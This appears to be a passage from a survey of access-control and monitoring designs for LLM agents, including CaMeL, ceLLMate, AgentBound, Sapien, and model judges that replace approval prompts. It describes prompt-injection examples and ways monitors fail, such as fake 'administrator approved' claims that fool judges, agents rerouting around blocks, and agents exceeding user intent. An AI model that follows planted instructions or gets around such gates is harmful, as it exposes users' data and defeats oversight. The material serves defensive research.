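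CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, also tracks data but intervenes earlier. It derives the plan from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted data. As Zhou and Zhang describe it, CaMeL separates planning from data processing, and an interpreter carries out the plan, tracks which values depend on which, and checks policies at each tool call. In the supplier example, the plan would be to read the document, summarise it and send the summary to the user. The attacker's text could distort the summary, but it couldn't add a step that reads an internal file. FORGE, by contrast, lets the agent follow the attacker's instructions up to the forbidden email.

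Fixing the plan early probably makes some tasks impossible. When a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, as in Progent's main example, the steps depend on text the agent hasn't read yet. FORGE lets the agent plan as it goes.

Untrusted data can also do harm within a fixed plan. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a workflow that queries a source about whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". The answer carries very little information, but it can determine whether confidential data leaves the organisation. They therefore distinguish between supplying evidence and having the authority to approve an action. If the user has already permitted a message to Alice, a trusted directory can establish which address belongs to her. But if a document contains an instruction to copy Bob in as well, that would be a new disclosure, which the document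 has no authority to approve.

*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng et al., 2025) points out that CaMeL needs tools whose calls have a clear meaning. An agent that operates a web browser has no such tools. It clicks at a position on the screen, and the same click can open an email or delete it.

### Confining the surroundings

Meng and colleagues built ceLLMate, a browser extension that checks the requests the browser sends to websites. It doesn't try to interpret the agent's clicks, because a click that changes anything on a website has to produce such a request. When they forbade an agent to go directly to the site Hacker News, it found the site through a search engine and clicked on the result. A rule about requests applies to both routes.

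ceLLMate interprets the requests using a file called an agent sitemap, which the website's developers should supply. The sitemap matches requests to named actions. For example, a certain request to Amazon's checkout address counts as `PlaceOrder`. The developers or another trusted party also write policies for these actions. When a user asks an agent to buy something for at most 50 dollars, a language model selects the relevant policies and fills in the limit. The user confirms the selection, and fixed rules then apply.

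ceLLMate can't enforce the purchase limit from Amazon's order request alone, because the request doesn't include the total. Its extension reads the total from the checkout page and stores it until the agent places the order. The stored total is wrong if the agent changes a quantity and orders before the page has updated, so ceLLMate slows down rapid changes. The limit also applies to each order separately, so an agent could buy two carts of goods at 49 dollars each unless ceLLMate uses a counter to restrict it to one order.

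ceLLMate works only if the sitemap, the policies and the browser can be trusted and no other extension interferes with requests. If the sitemap is incomplete, the user is no better protected than without ceLLMate. The extension also doesn't track data, so a policy that lets an agent comment on a software project doesn't stop the agent from putting private information in the comment. Meng and colleagues report that ceLLMate can block the attacks in WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, and increases running time by 7.25% to 15%. It also rejects requests that don't name a website, such as "purchase a coffee maker".

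*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) restricts what an agent's tools can access. Programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol often run on the user's computer with all of the user's permissions. AgentBound runs each program in an isolated container with its own view of files and the network. A manifest lists the kinds of access the program needs, such as reading files or connecting to the network. When the program starts, the user limits this access to particular folders and web addresses, and the container blocks everything else.

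Suppose an agent writes documentation, using one program to read code and another to fetch web pages. An attacker has changed a tool's description to tell the agent to empty every file it reads and send the contents to an outside site. Even if the agent obeys and nothing detects the attack, both steps fail, because the container gives the first program read-only access to the code folder and lets the second connect only to the documentation site.

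AgentBound can't stop an attack that stays within the permitted access, a limit that Bühler and colleagues also call the semantic gap. In their tests, one malicious tool instructed the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another address. The transfer used a permitted service and differed from a legitimate one only in an argument. AgentBound also failed to stop an attack that inserted commands into a database query, because the program needed the database for its normal work.

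AgentBound caused little delay, adding 0.6 milliseconds or less to an average operation and roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds to the start of each program. False blocks are more likely to come from incomplete manifests. Bühler and colleagues had language models write manifests and compared 48 of them with versions written by people. The two versions agreed on 787 of 816 decisions about whether a program needed a type of access. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the model left out a type of access that the person had included, so the container would block the function that needed it.

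The AgentBound paper also reports that developers confirmed 80.9% of the manifests for their own programs, but this figure is based on only 21 decisions, of which 17 were acceptances and four were rejections. Of the 96 developer teams contacted, about 71 didn't respond and four were still discussing the question. AgentBound's protection also depends on the container software, the Linux kernel and the systems that run the tools' code being trustworthy.

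Tight confinement interferes less with an agent's work if the agent looks for a plan that fits within it. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways of preparing a report. One processes approved records on the company's own computers, and the other sends a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. If both produce an adequate report, an agent that considers only the second will ask for access that the task doesn't need. Zhou and Zhang suggest that the agent first search for a plan that needs only the permissions it already has, and ask the user for more only if there is none.

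### Restrictions that disappear between interfaces

These methods work at different interfaces, so a company that combines them has to pass each restriction from one component to the next. Zhou and Zhang, in their November 2026 survey of access control for agents, show how a restriction can get lost. In their example, a user permits an agent to send a particular summary to Alice, and the system correctly records both the summary and the recipient in its policy. It then issues a credential for the mail service that lets the holder send mail but doesn't restrict the content or recipient. The service checks the credential correctly and accepts a message to Bob, which the user didn't permit, even though every component followed its own rules.

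The survey states the condition for avoiding this. Let *P* be the approved policy and *M(P)* the credentials and rules that implement it. Let *E(M(P))* be all the effects that this implementation allows, and let *α* translate those effects into the policy's own terms. The implementation preserves the policy's restrictions if

*α(E(M(P)))* ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧,

where ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits. With the general mail credential, *E(M(P))* includes a message to any address. The translation *α* turns a message to Bob's address into "send to Bob", which isn't in ⟦*P*⟧, so the condition fails. The company can repair this by putting the recipient and the content into the credential, if the mail service is able to check them, or by checking both before the request reaches the service.

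The condition lets an implementation allow less than the policy does, which causes false blocks, but not more. A program can check the condition if the policy and the tools' effects are both written in a suitable formal language, the translation never leaves out a possible effect, and the monitor covers every way the agent can act. The check still relies on trusting the translation, which is the sitemap in ceLLMate and the contract in systems that use effect contracts.

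AgentBound's network permissions can lose a restriction in the same way. A company may want an agent to read documentation from a website. The container implements this as permission to connect to the site's address, which usually also lets the agent send data to the site. If the site has a public comment page, the agent could post the company's code there.

A limit can also fail when an agent delegates work. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user authorises the purchase of one item. The agent passes the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Each buys one, so the user gets two items even though neither agent exceeded its own limit. To prevent this, agents must reserve a purchase in a shared record before making it. Checking how many purchases the user's limit still allows and reserving one must be a single step, or both agents could reserve the same purchase.

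Retries can break the same limit. If an order times out, the shop may have received it anyway. An identifier for each order, like the one ScopeGate requires for payments, lets the shop recognise an exact repeat. But after a timeout, an agent may make a new plan, with different arguments or a different shop, and the new order won't carry the old identifier. Zhou and Zhang recommend treating the item as possibly bought until the first shop confirms what happened to the order.

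## Who should judge the cases that depend on meaning?

A monitor can have the full text of an email, its recipients and the source of every sentence, and still have no exact way to decide whether the text discloses personal data. Under Ray's rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, the monitor can check the recipient exactly, but whether the text contains personal data is a semantic predicate, a condition that depends on meaning. The sentence "Her scan on Tuesday showed that the tumour has grown" contains no name, number or address, yet in an email about a particular customer it is plainly personal. A person or a model has to judge such cases, and both make mistakes.

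### The best trade-off between misses and false blocks

A model judge usually scores each call on how likely it is to break the policy, and the gate blocks every call that scores at or above a threshold. The miss rate is the share of forbidden calls that the gate allows, and the false-block rate is the share of permitted calls that it blocks.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, 20 of them forbidden, and the gate has a miss rate of 5% and a false-block rate of 10%. It allows 0.05 × 20 = 1 forbidden call and blocks the other 19, along with 0.10 × 980 = 98 permitted ones. Although both error rates sound low, only 19 of the 117 blocks, about one in six, are correct, because forbidden calls are rare.

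These figures could come from a judge with three possible scores:

| Judge's score | Forbidden calls | Permitted calls |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | 20 |
| Medium | 3 | 78 |
| Low | 1 | 882 |

Blocking calls with high or medium scores gives 1 miss and 98 false blocks. Blocking only those with high scores gives 4 misses and 20 false blocks. A gate can get results between these two by also blocking some of the medium-score calls at random. Blocking a third of them gives 3 misses and 46 false blocks on average.

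Ray uses a classical result from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to show that nobody can do better with these scores. For any tolerated miss rate, the rule with the fewest false blocks first blocks calls with the score most overrepresented among forbidden calls, then works down. A wrapper, or extra software around the judge, can't improve on this rule if it has the same information. Three of the 81 calls with a medium score are forbidden, and the wrapper has nothing to separate them from the other 78.

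An exact check can improve the trade-off by reducing the number of calls that reach the judge. If 900 of the 980 permitted calls are emails to approved recipients, the gate can allow them without sending them to the judge. If the judge's error rates stay the same on the other 100 calls, it makes 8 false blocks instead of 98 and still misses one forbidden call.

A low miss rate gives limited protection over a long run. If each call has a 2% chance of being forbidden, the judge misses 5% of forbidden calls, and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one forbidden call gets through in 1,000 is 1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.05)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

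### When blocking changes what the agent does next

The best trade-off holds for a fixed stream of calls, in which the verdict on one call doesn't affect the next. But real agents react to verdicts. If a gate blocks an email, the agent may give up, ask the user, or put the same text in a calendar invitation.

Ray uses two imaginary systems to show why this matters. In both, the agent makes two calls, and the judge gives every call the same score, so the scores can't help the gate tell forbidden calls from permitted ones. The first call is forbidden with probability 0.2, and if the gate allows it, the second is always harmless. A company that accepts no risk must block the first call. In system A, the agent then proposes a harmless call, which the gate can allow. In system B, the agent tries another route, and this second call is forbidden half the time, so the gate must block it too. On average,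 the gate blocks 0.8 permitted calls per run in A and 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 in B.

The two systems behave identically without a gate, so a company cannot tell which one it has by studying recorded runs and judges' scores, however much data it collects. To find out, it has to run the agent with the gate switched on.

Keeping a record of what it blocked can also improve a gate. In another of Ray's models, the agent's second proposal always gets a low score, but it is much more likely to be forbidden if the first one scored high. With a 5% limit on the risk per run, the best gate with a memory blocked 0.55 permitted proposals on average, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that used only the current score and step number, and 1.14 for the best fixed threshold.

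### What calibration promises

A company can choose its threshold with conformal risk control, a method that guarantees a limit on how often the judge misses a forbidden call. The company collects examples of forbidden calls, has the judge score them, and sets the threshold low enough that few score below it. With 99 examples and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. A new forbidden call is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it scores below the threshold at most 5% of the time.

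The limit is an average over possible sets of examples as well as over future calls, so a company with an unlucky set can have a miss rate above it. The limit also depends on future violations resembling the examples, and it doesn't cover false blocks. With fewer than 19 examples, the only threshold that satisfies a 5% limit blocks every call. If the limit applies to a run of 20 calls, the simplest version of the method divides the 5% by 20, and the company needs 399 examples to avoid blocking everything. Calibrating on whole runs removes this division but requires a collection of comparable runs.

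An attacker can make violations look different from the examples. For this case, Ray's guarantee adds the largest increase in the miss rate that the attacker can cause, multiplied by the number of calls. Testing a few attacks gives only a lower bound on this increase, but the guarantee requires an upper bound.

### Twenty-three judges and a live agent

Ray had 23 models score 132 short instructions from AgentDojo (97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals). The chance that a random attacker's goal scored higher than a random user request, with ties counted as half, ranged from 66% to 86% across the models. Larger models were not consistently better. None was clearly better than Gemma-2-9B, a small open model at 81%, but the test was too small to show that any of them was equally good.

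The calibrated thresholds blocked many user requests. With a 5% limit on missed attackers' goals, every judge had to block everything, because Ray calibrated on half the data at a time and each half had too few of them. With a 10% limit, Gemma missed 1% of the goals and blocked 78% of the user requests.

These figures probably understate what a judge can do in practice, because the judges saw the instructions without context and some of the attackers' goals look harmless on their own. A separate test used 123 pairs of cases with the same proposed call and identical text. In each pair, the instruction came from the user in one case and from a tool's output in the other. A model with 7 billion parameters scored the unauthorised version higher in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in only 15 and scored both versions equally in the rest.

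Ray also tested how easily a false claim could mislead the judges, by adding to each attacker's goal a short statement that an administrator had already approved it. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. Gemma's rose from 23% to 80%. The changes for the other three, which included two of Anthropic's models, could be due to chance.

To measure the effect of blocking, Ray ran a small agent on AgentDojo's tasks under attack, 949 times with each gate and 949 times without one:

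| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, lower threshold | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, higher threshold | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

The stricter gate stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. In the simulated office, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it cut the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter gate's reduction in attacks could be due to chance.

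Ray then repeated 389 of the runs and compared them in pairs. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off and five only when it was on. With the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next. Some of them may be ordinary variation, because even without a gate, 38 attacks succeeded instead of 45 when Ray repeated the same tasks with the same settings.

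### Judgements inside a policy

*Sapien*, a policy engine from researchers at Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, places each judgement about meaning inside a policy of exact rules. A language model writes a policy for each task, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. If the user asks the agent to email Alice a summary of `notes.md`, the policy lets the agent read that file and then send one email to Alice's address. Ordinary code checks the file, the order of the calls and the address. Code can't check whether the email is a faithful summary, so the policy calls a model, which receives only the document and the proposed email and answers yes or no.

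The email must pass every check, so the model can block calls that the exact rules would allow but can't override a block. If text in `notes.md` fools the model, the agent can still send only one email, and only to Alice, but the attacker may control the email's contents.

The agent completed only slightly fewer tasks with the policies in place. Across four models, it finished between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with a policy than without one. On a sample from Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, it succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy.

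The security test assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls the agent completely and every semantic check wrongly returns yes, so the results measure only the exact rules. On AgentDojo, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks, compared with 83% to 87% for simple lists of permitted tools. On the Toolathlon sample, the policies ruled out 62% to 85% and the lists 22% to 35%. On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks that the policies did not rule out depended on meaning, usually through the contents of a message or file. It is unknown how many of these a working judge would have caught.

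Sapien's semantic checks also produced some false blocks. One stopped an agent from updating a rent standing order because the simulated bank had stored it as a one-time payment. The semantic checks added 1.4 to 3.5 seconds to an average AgentDojo task, while the exact checks took less than a millisecond per step. When Sapien blocks a call, it gives the agent the reason instead of asking the user, which would shift the burden of enforcement to a person. On Toolathlon, the agent got past 84% of the blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo, the agent followed only 17 of 54 blocks with an allowed call.

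Google Cloud gives the model a wider role in a product called semantic governance. An administrator writes constraints in plain English, and a model judges every proposed call against them. The model also judges whether the call fits what the user asked for, unless the administrator turns this check off. A call goes ahead only if it passes every enabled check. This avoids the mistakes that a compiler such as NOMOS makes when it translates a policy into rules, but every verdict depends on how a model interprets the text.

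In one of Google's examples, the model must block an 89-dollar refund because a constraint forbids automated refunds above 75 dollars. A fixed rule would do this without error. The model is more useful when a user asks for a calendar summary and the agent proposes to send an email, because a rule based on a number or list can't determine whether the email belongs to the task. Google presents the product as an addition to fixed access controls, which remain in force. Its product overview gives no error rates.

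### Model judges in place of approval prompts

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for judges that decide in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the judge for its programming agent. Fixed rules let through harmless actions such as reading files, and a model judges the rest in two stages. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees. On a separate set of 52 dangerous actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 6.6%. Adding the second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first one flags, reduced false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. This is the trade-off that Ray describes, and Anthropic accepted more misses in order to interrupt users less often.

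In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

The judge sees the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' output, so the agent can't argue with it and text planted in the output can't sway it. When Anthropic added the explanations and tool output, the judge caught fewer of the 52 dangerous actions. An actual judge may use extra information badly, even though in theory it can't harm the best possible judge.

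OpenAI's version reviews only actions that would leave the agent's sandbox, the confined environment in which it normally works. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved and denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 needed review, the judge denied seven, and the agent stopped to ask a person about three. Trębacz and colleagues write that the system "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" and don't expect it to provide deterministic guarantees.

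### The case for human decision

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that a model can't replace the user as the judge of what the user wants. A model can compare an agent's actions with the user's request, but that request is often vague. "Fix this bug," for example, doesn't specify which files the agent may change. Only the user knows some of the missing facts, so a more capable model wouldn't find them either. Text planted to mislead the agent can also mislead the model judging it.

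They conclude that people should state their intentions directly, by approving an action, setting the agent's boundaries or writing a rule. Their last argument draws on 21 agent products that they examined up to April 2026. Of these, 15 asked users to approve actions, 16 let them set boundaries and 14 let them write policies. None had a model judge actions against the user's request.

That last finding is out of date. OpenAI released its reviewer in April 2026, and Anthropic made its judge the default for several Claude Code plans in August. Both still turn to a person in some cases. Claude Code, for instance, returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The argument from missing facts doesn't depend on what companies sell. The misses in Anthropic's test support it, because the judge misread what the user had agreed to.

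Wang, Li and Tian also accept that human approval works badly now. A single programming task can produce dozens of prompts, and users stop reading them. They answer the objection that people can't review so many actions by saying that designers should ask fewer and better questions. They point to browser warnings about insecure websites, which most users ignored until researchers simplified the wording and showed the warnings less often.

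### How well people decide

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because if 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they do examine some decisions.

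A better test is to insert a dangerous command and count how often it gets stopped. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a programming study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers stopped it in 143 cases, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's judge blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells the judge, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an environment made for the study, where they may have been less careful because a mistake couldn't damage their own projects.

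People did much better in a browser game by Alex Wauters, in which players approve or deny an agent's commands. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyses about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. Mean accuracy was 66.3%, so the average player missed one threat in three. Wauters cautions that about 34% of the commands were threats, far more than in real work, and that the players knew they were being tested and had limited time. The results are therefore more useful for comparing kinds of threat than for estimating how often people miss one at work.

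Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes the whole disk, but 35.0% of the commands that read passwords or other files outside the task. They did worst on `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of them approved. This command runs the script the project stores under the name "analyze", which in the game sent data to an outside server. The game displayed the script in a log just above the prompt. Players also blocked harmless commands. For example, 45% refused `rm -rf dist/`, which deletes files that the agent can easily rebuild.

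The right answer for `cat ~/.zshrc` depended on the player. The command displays a settings file in which some programmers store passwords, and 45.9% of players approved it. Programmers know whether they keep passwords there, but a model judge may not have that information.

### What the prompt shows

A reviewer can see as little of what an agent has done as a rule-based checker does. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the individual invoices into `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor, but the request doesn't show that the file contains the individual invoices.

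They asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests, with one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of all earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
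| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last kind of prompt stated that the attachment came from the individual invoices and would go to the auditor. Its advantage over the full log could be due to chance, so most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the short description. The prompt also depends on software that traces the file's origin, which detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test. Reviewers can't learn of a consequence that the software misses.

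Letting people write rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The rule writers stopped fewer of the seven actions than the other two groups did, by 20.1 and 14.5 percentage points. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then usually said yes when asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in their group, participants had approved 133.

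### Reproducible verdicts and judgements of intent

Some designers would accept only verdicts that anyone can reproduce. A rule that limits the agent to files under `/project` gives the same answer whatever the agent or an attacker writes. The false claim of approval that misled most of the judges in Ray's test would have no effect on a daily spending cap, because the counter doesn't use the text. An auditor can run the rule again years later and get the same result. Wang, Li and Tian also prefer exact rules to a model's guesses, as long as the user writes the rules.

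But a reproducible verdict can still be wrong. The opposing argument is that many policies have no exact version that anyone would want to use. Whether an agent may delete all the `.tmp` files in a project, for instance, depends on what the project uses them for. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules that developers write for programming agents with the agents' built-in permission controls. An automated count found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules, and checks by human reviewers suggest that the true share is lower. "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on what a file contains, which the permission controls don't inspect.

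Exact rules can handle part of a decision that depends on meaning. In interviews and a survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners care whether an action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it, as well as whether the agent is allowed to take it. The study recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. A fixed rule can often determine whether an action is allowed, but judging whether it matches the user's request usually requires a person or a model that has read the request.

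The two can also overlap in one system. Anthropic's judge now has a category of actions that it should refuse even if the user asks for them, such as sending secrets to an outside party. For these actions, the judge no longer has to decide whether the user consented, which is the question it most often got wrong. A model still decides whether a particular command would send a secret outside, so it can miss a command that does.
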